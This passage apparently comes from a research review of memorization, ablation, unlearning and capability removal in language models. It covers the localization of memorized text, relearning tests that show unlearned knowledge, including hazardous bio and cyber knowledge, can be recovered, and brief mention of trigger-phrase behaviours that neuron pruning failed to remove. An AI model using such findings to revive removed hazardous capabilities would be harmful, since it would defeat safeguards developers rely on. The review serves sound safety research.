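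*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues including Merullo, found a more orderly system in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The neurons form groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and other lengths, similar to the waves in Nanda and colleagues' small network. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

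The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even answers is both a heuristic and part of a cycle of length 2. They differ over whether the pieces form a system. For addition, Feucht and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months and the model answered "February". A collection of memorized sums would not explain that. But neither study examined OLMo-2, and Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division.

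The curvature edit alone cannot distinguish among the three explanations, because a memorized sum and a precise addition procedure can both have low average curvature if few tokens in the sample involve arithmetic. A better test would be to recalculate A and G on text full of sums and repeat the edit. Directions that serve a shared procedure should then rise in the ranking and survive the edit, while directions for individual sums missing from the sample should stay near the bottom. Bernstein and colleagues' results show that the choice of data can make this much difference.

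The edit may also have left the addition intact and damaged a later step. Llama-3.1-8B adds in layer 18 of 32, and later layers turn the sum into an answer. When the model named the wrong month, it had often computed the right sum internally, because copying its internal state into an addition problem produced that sum in 63% of trials. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise suggests that models may hold correct parts of an answer even when they write the wrong number. If OLMo-2 is organized like Llama, an edit to layers 23 to 25 would mostly affect the steps after addition.

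The wrong total for the sheep is compatible with a partly damaged procedure. The answer 220 is 40 less than the correct 260, and 40 is a multiple of 2, 5, 10 and 20 but not of 50 or 100. In a system like the one in Llama, the components with short cycles would still have been right, and only those with long cycles would have been wrong. But the numbers being added, 20, 80 and 160, are all multiples of 20, so a rough guess could also have been off by 40.

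## Whether memorized text has weights of its own

Researchers have stopped language models from reciting training text by disabling attention heads, neurons and single weights, and by removing weight directions with the curvature edit. They often conclude that the part they removed stores the text. That conclusion combines three claims: that removing the part suppresses recitation, that the part does little else, and that it stores the text. An ablation can establish the first without establishing the other two, because the removed weights may instead help the model recognize the passage or write it out.

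### Switching off attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled attention in one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters (*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*). Replacing the attention output with zero tends to make a model write gibberish, so they instead made each token attend only to itself. The layer could still process each token but could not bring in information from earlier ones.

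Disabling attention in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced recitation and hardly changed the scores on most other tests. Disabling it in the early layers also stopped recitation, but the models then did no better than guessing on the other tests. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization. Disabling a single layer had less effect in larger models, but disabling attention throughout a quarter of the layers brought exact recitation close to zero in all six models.

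However, exact recitation is an unusually strict test. One wrong token fails the whole passage, so a model with a 98% chance of getting each token right will complete only 36% of 50-token passages. Most of the other tests required only a choice between listed answers. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, but they compared the two texts position by position, so one extra word could make every later token count as wrong. Among the other tests, scores fell more on those that involve continuing a text than on those that involve reasoning about a question. Disabling attention may therefore have harmed the model's ability to continue text in general, with the largest drop in recitation because it allows no mistakes.

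Deleting a model's smallest weights can reduce memorization whether the deletions are in early or late layers. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) tested this in parts of several Pythia models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the share of sampled passages reproduced from memory fell from 2.2% to 1.2% after pruning the first quarter of the layers, to 1.0% after pruning the last quarter, and to 0.8% after pruning only the attention weights in all layers. Pruning the attention weights also harmed the prediction of ordinary text most, raising perplexity from 7.4 to 10.8, while perplexity stayed below 9 after the other cuts.

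### Heads chosen without memorized text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for attention heads that a model could do without. They put a switch in front of every head and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They did not use memorized passages to choose the heads. As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results of five random selections. These are the results for prompts and continuations of 32 tokens:

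| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | None | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 chosen | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 chosen | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 chosen | 3,500 | 6.73 |
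| Pythia-6.9B | 374 random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Removing heads at random also suppressed most of the recitation, but it wrecked the models' ability to predict ordinary text. The choice of heads therefore mattered mainly for preserving that ability. Recitation seems to depend on so many heads that removing more than a third of them, whichever they are, stops the models from reciting most passages. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set, and removing it also suppressed recitation. They conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads.

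For GPT-2-XL, the paper gives exactly the same numbers of recited passages after removing 558 random heads as after removing 729, so at least one set of numbers is probably a mistake. The Pythia results do not have this problem.

With the chosen heads removed, the models could still predict Wikipedia text but lost most of their ability to recite memorized text. But after each selection, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested ordinary prediction only on the kind of text they had used to choose the heads. So some of the improvement in perplexity may come from fitting the model to Wikipedia, and the results don't show whether factual recall or arithmetic survived.

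The pruned models may also have kept much of the memorized information. In the intact Pythia-2.8B, the margin between the raw scores of the most likely and second most likely next token averaged 8.79 on memorized text and 2.01 on other text. After pruning, the margins were 3.60 and 1.86. The margin was still about twice as large on memorized text, even though the model could no longer recite most of the passages exactly. This difference may be due to memorized passages being more predictable, since the researchers did not match the two sets for predictability. In Wang and Bagci's study, tasks with larger margins were harder to destroy, yet recitation was lost early despite its large margins. That is easier to explain if a few wrong tokens are enough to fail the recitation test.

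### Choosing weights for particular passages

Other methods use memorized passages to choose which weights to remove. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, trained a mask that marks each weight to be kept or deleted. One version, Subnet, is trained to select weights that a model needs to reproduce a given set of passages. BalancedSubnet adds a penalty for selecting weights that also matter for other text.

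In Pythia-6.9B, Subnet reduced recitation of the passages from 89.3% to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation slightly less, to 6.5%, but raised perplexity only to 22.7. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, BalancedSubnet reduced recitation from 53.5% to 9.1% and raised perplexity only from 22.0 to 23.0.

This is better evidence that memorized text has its own weights than the attention experiments are, because the search found a fairly harmless way to suppress the chosen passages. But the comparison also shows that different sets of weights can suppress the same passages, and that most of these sets may be harmful to remove. BalancedSubnet itself raised the larger model's perplexity by 17%, so some of the weights it deleted were useful for other text.

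Deleting single weights generally suppressed recitation in the Pythia models better than deleting whole neurons. This fits Liu and Lu's finding that a rule and memorized answers can share neurons. Some memorized behavior was also much harder to localize. Sakarvadia and colleagues trained four-layer language models either on slightly corrupted passages or on trigger phrases that the model had to follow with a fixed token. Five methods that delete neurons all stopped the models from reciting the corrupted passages, but none weakened the response to the trigger phrases, while BalancedSubnet removed both behaviors.

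In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested more directly whether the neurons that store a memorized passage are specific to it. They selected neurons for one passage, removed them, and checked the effect on other passages the model had memorized. The best of their five selection methods, Hard Concrete, trains a mask over neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of MLP neurons it selected made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the passage's tokens. The researchers supplied the correct preceding text for each prediction so that one error could not cause the next, which makes the result stronger evidence of suppression than a count of exact recitations.

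However, none of the five methods could erase the chosen passage without also harming others. The selected neurons may belong to a mechanism that all recitation uses, or they may represent something that several passages share, such as legal wording. A shared mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because the BalancedSubnet mask that Merullo and colleagues trained on other passages left most of the famous quotations they tested intact.

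### Starting a passage and writing it out

Menta and colleagues point to the highest layers, but Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues point to the lower ones in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024). They studied 442 paragraphs that the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, could recite. For each paragraph, they calculated the gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Memorized paragraphs had relatively larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did.

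One attention head in layer 1 attended more to rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and token frequency. Rare or distinctive tokens can strongly affect recitation. In one newsletter notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the matching continuation from 50 tokens to 5. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look it up.

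Stoehr and colleagues also retrained the model to forget memorized paragraphs by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights, while changing a random 0.1% did not work. But a large gradient means that a small change to the weight has a large effect on the training goal, so editing these weights can stop the model from producing a paragraph stored elsewhere. For this reason, Chang and colleagues only removed neurons and did not retrain them. Stoehr and colleagues themselves say that memorization is spread over many layers and components.

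The results for low and high layers are compatible because reciting a passage requires the model both to recognize it from the prompt and to produce each next token. Lower layers could pick out the distinctive words that identify the passage, and upper layers could use that information to choose each token, in which case damage to either would stop the recitation. Menta and colleagues' method could not have isolated a role for the lower layers, because disabling attention there also ruined the model's other abilities.

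The relevant layers also depend on the kind of passage. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages by the attention patterns those passages produced in Pythia models, then checked which layers had been most useful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the patterns for guessed passages stood out most in the lower layers, especially layer 6, where the continuation often attended to similar text in the prompt. Those for recalled passages stood out most in the final layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them.

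Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code. Strict syntax makes code easier to guess, so this may have made the lower layers look more important for memorization in general. The evidence is indirect because Dentan and colleagues did not disable any layers and looked only at attention, not MLP blocks.

### A model that never saw the passage

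In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) compared two copies of a partly trained Pythia model to measure how much recitation depends on general language ability. They continued training both copies on the same data, but inserted new passages at regular intervals into the data for one copy. They then analysed 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that this copy had memorized.

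The other copy, which had never seen the passages, predicted about 25% of these tokens correctly. The share is probably higher for ordinary text, because some of the passages were shuffled tokens, which are almost impossible to guess. A model can therefore recite a passage without storing every word of it.

Some memorized tokens did not depend on the prompt that triggered the recitation. Huang, Yang and Potts replaced the internal state at each position in the prompt with one from unrelated text and checked whether the next memorized token changed. Tokens later in a passage changed less often. A closing bracket, for example, might depend only on the opening bracket before it.

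They then copied internal states from the model that had memorized the passages into the one that had not. Copying the state after the last layer made the second model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were largely interchangeable. But copying the state at a single layer produced only one or two memorized tokens in a row, and almost never four, so no single state in the prompt contained the whole passage.

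A further test measured how much of the work the second model's own weights could do. The researchers either gave one of its MLP blocks the input from the memorizing model or directly copied in the output of the memorizing model's block. They compared how often each change produced the next memorized token:

reuse = (success with copied input − baseline) / (success with copied output − baseline)

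As a baseline, Huang, Yang and Potts used the success rate when they copied everything else at that layer but left the MLP block's input unchanged. If the baseline were 10%, the copied input gave 34% and the copied output gave 50%, reuse would be (34 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 60%. They tested attention blocks in the same way. Reuse was above 50% in most layers, so weights that had never been trained on the passages could do much of the processing needed to recite them. It fell to about 30% in the MLP blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4. Huang, Yang and Potts think these parts probably store memorized information, and Stoehr and colleagues' view of the lower layers is similar.

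Models could also memorize passages when the researchers froze their attention heads and left them only the attention patterns they had already learned. Recitation can therefore depend on attention heads that learned nothing about the passage. This makes the studies that suppressed recitation by disabling attention heads weaker evidence that those heads store the text, since disabling them may only cut the model off from text stored elsewhere.

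Huang, Yang and Potts conclude that memorization is so intertwined with general ability that removing it without harming the model will be very difficult. They also found that methods that appeared to remove passages often failed when the prompts changed slightly. Still, memorized text does leave a trace in the weights. The model that never saw the passages failed to predict about three-quarters of the tokens. Because it started out identical to the copy that saw them and trained on almost the same data, the missing information must lie in the differences between their weights. Those differences may be small and partly concentrated in the lower layers, but they can produce the passage only together with the rest of the model. The copying experiments used a model with just 160 million parameters, so larger models could store memorized text differently.

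### Looking for text in known weights

Nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a passage, so a localization method's errors may go unnoticed. Chang and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the weights themselves. They collected 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a copy of a model until it had memorized the sentence, updating only the outgoing weights of a random 1% of its MLP neurons. They then tested whether localization methods could find those neurons.

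When Hard Concrete selected 1% of the neurons in each layer, it found 30 to 50% of the neurons that held the new information, depending on the model. A random selection would find 1%. Selecting the neurons that contributed most strongly to the layer's output while the model processed the sentence found only 2 to 8%. The best methods therefore do better than chance, but they miss at least half of the relevant neurons even when the experimenter has confined the new information to 1% of the model's neurons.

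Some of the neurons selected by mistake may still be necessary for reciting the sentence. The methods search for neurons that affect the output, which include neurons that already helped the model write English before it learned the sentence. Removing them could suppress the sentence without removing the weights that store it.

The test also probably makes localization easier than it is in practice, because ordinary training can spread a passage over any of the weights. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that memorized text has no weights of its own. Suppressing the text is also weak evidence that a search has found those weights. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) proposes isolating memorized text during training instead of searching for it afterwards, which is one way to avoid this uncertainty.

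## Whether ablated content is erased: consequences for unlearning

A model that has stopped reciting a passage may have lost the information or may still hold it in weights that no longer produce the text. A recitation test gives the same score in both cases. The difference matters for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds specified content. Later training may bring back content that is still in the weights.

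Relearning helps tell the two cases apart. An experimenter trains the damaged network a little further and measures how fast the lost ability returns and whether it also returns for items not in the retraining data.

### Recovery of items that nobody retrained

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to match written words to meanings, damaged it, and retrained it on most of the pairs. Performance also improved on the pairs they had left out. Because they had paired words and meanings at random, the retrained pairs contained no information about the others, so some information about the omitted pairs must have survived the damage.

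Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, explain the effect with a network that has only two weights, a and b, and one output:

output = a × (first input) + b × (second input)

Suppose training has set both weights, a and b, to 1, and the network has learned two associations. Inputs of 1 and 0 should give 1, and inputs of 0.6 and 0.8 should give 1.4. Damage then changes a to 2 and b to 1.5, so both outputs are too high by 1. Retraining on the second association alone changes each weight in proportion to its input, which lowers a to 1.4 and b to 0.7. This corrects the second output and also reduces the error on the first from 1 to 0.4, because both associations use weight a.

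Retraining can also do harm. If the damage had changed a to 1.5 and b to 0, the same retraining would have raised a to 1.8, increasing the error on the first association from 0.5 to 0.8. But in both cases the two weights taken together end up closer to their original values, so improvement is more likely than harm.

Stone and Jupp prove that when a linear network with at least as many weights as associations is randomly damaged, relearning some associations is more likely than not to improve performance on the others. The probability averages 68% with two weights, and approaches 100% as the number of weights and the number of associations grow in proportion.

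When a network relearns some of its associations, its squared error on the others falls, on average, by a fraction equal to the number relearned divided by the number of weights. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of that error in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000.

Even unrelated training can bring back some of what a network has lost. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, trained a network on 100 pairs of patterns, disturbed its weights with random noise, and then taught it five new pairs. After one pass through the new pairs, performance on the old ones improved in 65% of 380 runs. When the damage came from training on other pairs instead of noise, 63% of runs improved at first, but that share fell below half after the fifth pass. Stone and Jupp prove that training on new associations restores less on average than training on old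 ones.

### Recovery depends on where the damage is

Plaut's *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1992, developed further in a 1996 article) compared two lesions of a network that read 40 words. Like the one he built with Shallice, the network had a direct pathway and a clean-up loop. One lesion removed half the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, and the other removed 30% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units. After each lesion, the network read about 20% of the words correctly, and Plaut then retrained it on half the words.

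After the clean-up lesion, the network relearned more than 90% of the retrained words in under 20 passes, and its score on the words left out of retraining rose from 20% to 68%. After the lesion near the letters, it needed more than 40 passes to reach 90%, and its score on the left-out words did not improve.

Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction for one also helps the others. But in the connections from the letters, corrections for different words don't reinforce one another, because words that look alike usually have unrelated meanings.

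Some patients with brain damage recover in the first way. EE, a postal worker who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings, practised 12 words containing "-ough". He read four of them correctly before therapy and all 12 afterwards. He also improved from one to seven on 12 similar words that he did not practise. Other patients improve only on the words they practise.

The relearning test can therefore show that information about the omitted items survived, if they recover, but it can't show that the information was erased. Items may fail to recover because the retraining didn't repair the damage that affects them.

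### Pruned concepts in new neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, retrained small language models after pruning. One was DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter model they had trained to label names in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly each distinguished place names from other words, and zeroed the top half. The model's score for labelling names, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it rose back to 0.915.

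The neurons that now represented place names were in earlier layers than the deleted ones, and they had often responded to related concepts before the pruning. Checking only the original location would have missed that the concept had returned.

The retraining data contained place names, so this experiment doesn't show that knowledge of them survived the pruning. The original training on this task had taken only three passes, and the model may have learned the task again. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting the same number of neurons at random did more harm than deleting the chosen ones, and eight passes of retraining still restored the original score. Recovery after layer removal is just as hard to interpret when the model is retrained directly on the ability it lost.

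### Facts that the retraining could not have taught

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem with a design much like that of 1986. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer only if the weights would look the same whichever year was true:

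I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the amount of information that one variable gives about another. Nobody can calculate this amount for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining.

One study applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One method increased the model's error on the target text, one disrupted its internal activations, and one trained it on wrong answers. The study then retrained each model on some of the target facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from them. For facts learned in the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the intact model reached after the same retraining. That figure doesn't correct for guessing on the multiple-choice questions. If the intact model scored 60% with four options, an unlearned model at 88% of that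 would score about 53%. Its margin above chance would be 79% of the intact model's, so it would still have most of the knowledge.

Stronger unlearning did not stop retraining from recovering the target knowledge. In one test, Deeb and Roger disrupted the activations so heavily that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back much of it. Severe damage to a model's other abilities therefore does not show that the target knowledge has been erased.

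Random damage can't easily explain such a large recovery. The retraining used 628 facts, and the model has 8 billion weights, so Stone and Jupp's formula would predict almost no improvement on the other facts. The formula covers only linear networks, but the actual recovery was far larger than it predicts. More likely, unlearning suppressed all the target facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for some undid it for the rest.

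Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the information. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. They point out that the test can still miss information if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network.

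The results differed when the models had learned the birthdays through brief extra training, without any restriction on layers. Two of the three unlearning methods then left them with less than 35% of the intact model's accuracy after retraining. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% at most, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) also reports that models of text and images forget facts from their original training more slowly than facts added later. One reason it gives is that a model can forget later additions without other losses by returning to its earlier weights, but no such earlier version exists for knowledge from the original training. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then ask it to forget them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

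### Equal scores, different remains

More recent evaluations confirm that accuracy after unlearning doesn't reliably show how much knowledge remains. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models with nearly identical accuracy on the target facts and finds that they regain different amounts of held-out knowledge after retraining. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify outcomes by whether the loss is reversible and whether it also ruins other abilities. After a single unlearning request, retraining on the target text usually brought accuracy on that text back close to its original 78.9%, though some of this recovery may be new learning. They found only one case in which the loss seemed permanent and other abilities stayed intact.

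The order of loss resembles that seen under ablation. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moves the weights in small steps from those of the original model to those of the unlearned one:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t rises from 0 to 1, verbatim recitation falls first and knowledge of the content falls later. Stopping when the recitation ends would leave a model that could still answer questions about the text.

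Some methods do better. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), facts removed by JensUn++ did not return after further training on harmless data. This is a milder test than retraining on related target facts, but other methods have failed it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training on harmless data tends to revive forgotten content in unlearned models.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) shows that a model that no longer recalls a fact can often infer it from related facts that unlearning left in place. This defeats the purpose of unlearning if the fact was private, even though it isn't a failure to erase the stored fact.

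A network's internal activations can also provide evidence that unlearned content remains. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one method reduced an image network's accuracy on each of ten unlearned classes to 10% or less, but a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) still identified 36 to 78% of those images. Some of the probe's accuracy may not reflect memory, since Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes scored above chance even on untrained networks.

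### Copying behavior into a fresh network

The clearest evidence that a model's behavior does not show whether content has been erased comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

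A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, then learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. All three behaved almost identically before the final training, so the difference must come from what the first model's weights still held. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic, keeping addition and subtraction and removing multiplication and division.

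One possible remedy is to apply an ordinary unlearning method and then distill the result into a fresh network. The new network learns only from the old one's outputs, so it does not inherit what remains in the old weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the distilled networks relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned originals, and sometimes nearly as slowly as networks that had never had it. How much distillation helped depended on the unlearning method. For arithmetic, one method left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less after it.

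Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Random noise N, scaled by β, replaces part of the old network, and α sets how much. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α made the removed ability harder to relearn but required more computation to repair the rest. At the strongest setting, the network resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computation.

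Unlike attempts to find the weights that hold a passage, this method doesn't require knowing where the unwanted content is. It damages everything alike, and during the repair the teacher demonstrates only the abilities that the developer wants to keep.

The remedy is less convincing outside these small models. Lee and colleagues also applied it to Gemma-2-2B, targeting hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge measured by a test. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and some other methods made a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

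### The AI Engram proposal

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose to locate memories directly. They borrow four criteria from neuroscience for identifying an engram, the physical trace of a memory in the brain. The trace should respond only to the target and reproduce the internal state that goes with the memory. Adding the trace should create the memory, and removing it should abolish the memory.

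They turn these criteria into a formula for the part of each weight matrix W that belongs to the target:

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Σ⁺ records which activations enter W together when the network processes the target, and Σ⁻ does the same for inputs whose processing should not change. † marks the matrix equivalent of division. In the simplest case, if the target contributes nine-tenths of the squared activation along some direction, the formula assigns nine-tenths of W's response in that direction to the trace. Subtracting W⁺ from W removes the trace. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit uses a similar table of activations but does not need examples of the target.

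On image networks, subtracting the trace of one class destroyed accuracy on that class but left accuracy on the others largely intact. Kwon and colleagues then tested Llama-3.2-1B on invented facts it had learned in extra training. They scored recitation on a scale where 1 is the model before unlearning and 0 is a model that never saw the facts. Their method scored 0.03, while the best of eight methods that retrain the model scored 0.09. Their method did worse on privacy, scoring 0.65 against 0.95 for the best alternative. A privacy score of 1 means the model's outputs on the facts look like those of a model that never saw them.

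Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memories are stored mainly in three kinds of weights, because editing only these worked as well overall as editing every kind. Two of the three determine which tokens an attention head attends to, and the third helps determine which MLP neurons respond. One would expect these weights to control access to stored information, so the edit may have blocked the model's access to facts that other weights still hold.

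Another result suggests that the trace is not the stored memory. When the researchers applied the formula to only the weight changes from the extra training, the recitation score was 0.62, compared with 0.03 for the full weights. They attribute this to errors that build up from layer to layer. They say their method finds a part of the trained network that serves a function, and does not reconstruct what learning added.

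The main experiments do not include a relearning test, so they show that the edit suppresses the facts but not that it erases them. The facts were also added through extra training, and Deeb and Roger found facts added this way easier to remove.

### What a claim of erasure needs

The same gap affects most pruning results on memorized text, so a drop in recitation or recall is not by itself evidence of erasure. The content has sometimes come back when researchers retrained a network after ablation. For example, Maini and colleagues reset single layers of an image classifier and retrained them on correctly labelled images, and most of the wrong labels returned.

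Fast recovery doesn't prove that content was hidden either. A network trained on English and addition may quickly learn a new English passage or multiplication, even if neither was in its training data. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a measure because, without a baseline, a given number of training steps is consistent with the information being either hidden or gone. The baseline has to be a control model with the same design and training except for the content in question, like Lee and colleagues' English-only model.

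The control also helps distinguish avoidance from ignorance. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares methods that push a model away from the target text with methods that try to restore the earlier predictions. It reports that the first kind leaves the model's predictions further from those of a model retrained without the text. A model that never learned a fact will sometimes guess it, but a model trained to avoid the answer may give it less often than chance.

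For pruned networks, the control needs the same ablation. A network that has lost half its weights or a quarter of its layers may be slow to learn anything, so slow relearning could reflect that general damage rather than loss of the passage.

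## Removing a whole capability

Some developers want to remove an entire ability, such as breaking into computers, or a field of knowledge, such as virology. This is harder than suppressing a passage, because an ability combines knowledge specific to it with procedures that other tasks share. To write a program in Perl, a model needs Perl's commands and punctuation, which are of little use elsewhere. It also has to understand the request, plan the steps and keep track of variables, as it would in Python. If a developer deletes only the Perl-specific part, the model may relearn Perl from a manual in its prompt, but deleting the shared part also damages the model's ability to write Python.

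*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives a small example of this dependence. Its networks had to tell whether an odd number of certain on-off inputs were on. Four simple tasks each used four inputs, and a compound task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on both the simple and compound tasks, 27 learned the compound one, but none of 40 trained on the compound task alone did, even after two billion examples. The successful networks probably solved the compound task by combining their answers to the simple ones. If so, removing a simple skill would also remove the compound one.

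### Pruning the neurons most specific to code

An early attempt on language models came from Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They tried to remove programming while keeping the ability to predict other text. Their method, selective pruning, needs a forget set, here computer code, and a retain set, here general text with most of the code filtered out. Each neuron gets a score:

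score = (average size of activation on the forget set) / (average size of activation on the retain set + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it stays longer even though it is more active on code than the first. At each step, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores, because the remaining neurons may take over some of the deleted neurons' functions.

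Accuracy here is how often a model predicted the next token correctly. In OPT-6.7B, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general text had fallen by 20%. The loss on code was therefore about seven times the loss on general text at the first point and about four times at the second, so the earlier deletions were more selective.

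The method also worked in reverse, removing the ability to handle general text and sparing code. Success in both directions is good evidence of some specialization, but not necessarily for programming. Code looks different from prose, and a neuron that responds to brackets or indentation would score highly whether or not it helps to solve a problem. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or the ability to handle text formatted as code. Python was harder to separate from code in general, as expected if programming languages share procedures. The retain set in that test also contained some Python, which made a clean separation impossible.

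### Later attempts on Python and Perl

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B with the opposite aim of keeping its Python ability and discarding the rest. They estimated how much each MLP neuron mattered for predicting Python code, deleted those that mattered least, and retrained the model on Python. After moderate retraining, a model with randomly deleted neurons did just as well. Their estimates therefore did not identify a separate set of "Python" neurons. The researchers did not measure how much of the model's other abilities survived.

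*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that the choice of neurons to remove mattered much more in models specialized for one task. Removing the 10% of neurons most specific to the task made performance collapse, while removing 30 to 35% of the less critical ones left much of it intact. But further training restored much of the lost performance, as it did in Lo and colleagues' models.

Next-token measures like those in the 2024 study can also misjudge how much of an ability is left. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B and graded the model by running its programs. They deleted no neurons. Their main method, representation misdirection, trains a model until its internal activations on the target text point in an arbitrary direction. The intact model solved 93.9% of the Perl problems. When they trained all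 36 layers, the share solved declined slowly to 45.5%, then dropped to 11.4% within six training steps. The probability that a model gave to correct Perl code did not reliably predict when its programs would stop working.

Proud and Fram wanted to halve Perl performance without lowering scores on Python or Bash, a language for system commands, by more than 10 percentage points. Training a single layer achieved this in all five runs, but eight Perl examples then restored at least half of the lost performance. Training more layers achieved it in at most two of five runs. In another test on all the layers, Bash passed its damage limit before Perl reached its target in three of five runs. Adding Bash to the material the training was meant to protect did not solve the problem. Four methods for locating the relevant weights or features either failed to beat untargeted controls or gave inconclusive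 results.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts which examples change which weights, so that developers know in advance what to delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it to remove abilities in three steps:

1. Before training, add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train on all the data. On chosen words in the texts to forget, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning. Other text updates all the weights as usual.
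3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the text to keep, to repair the damage.

One test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

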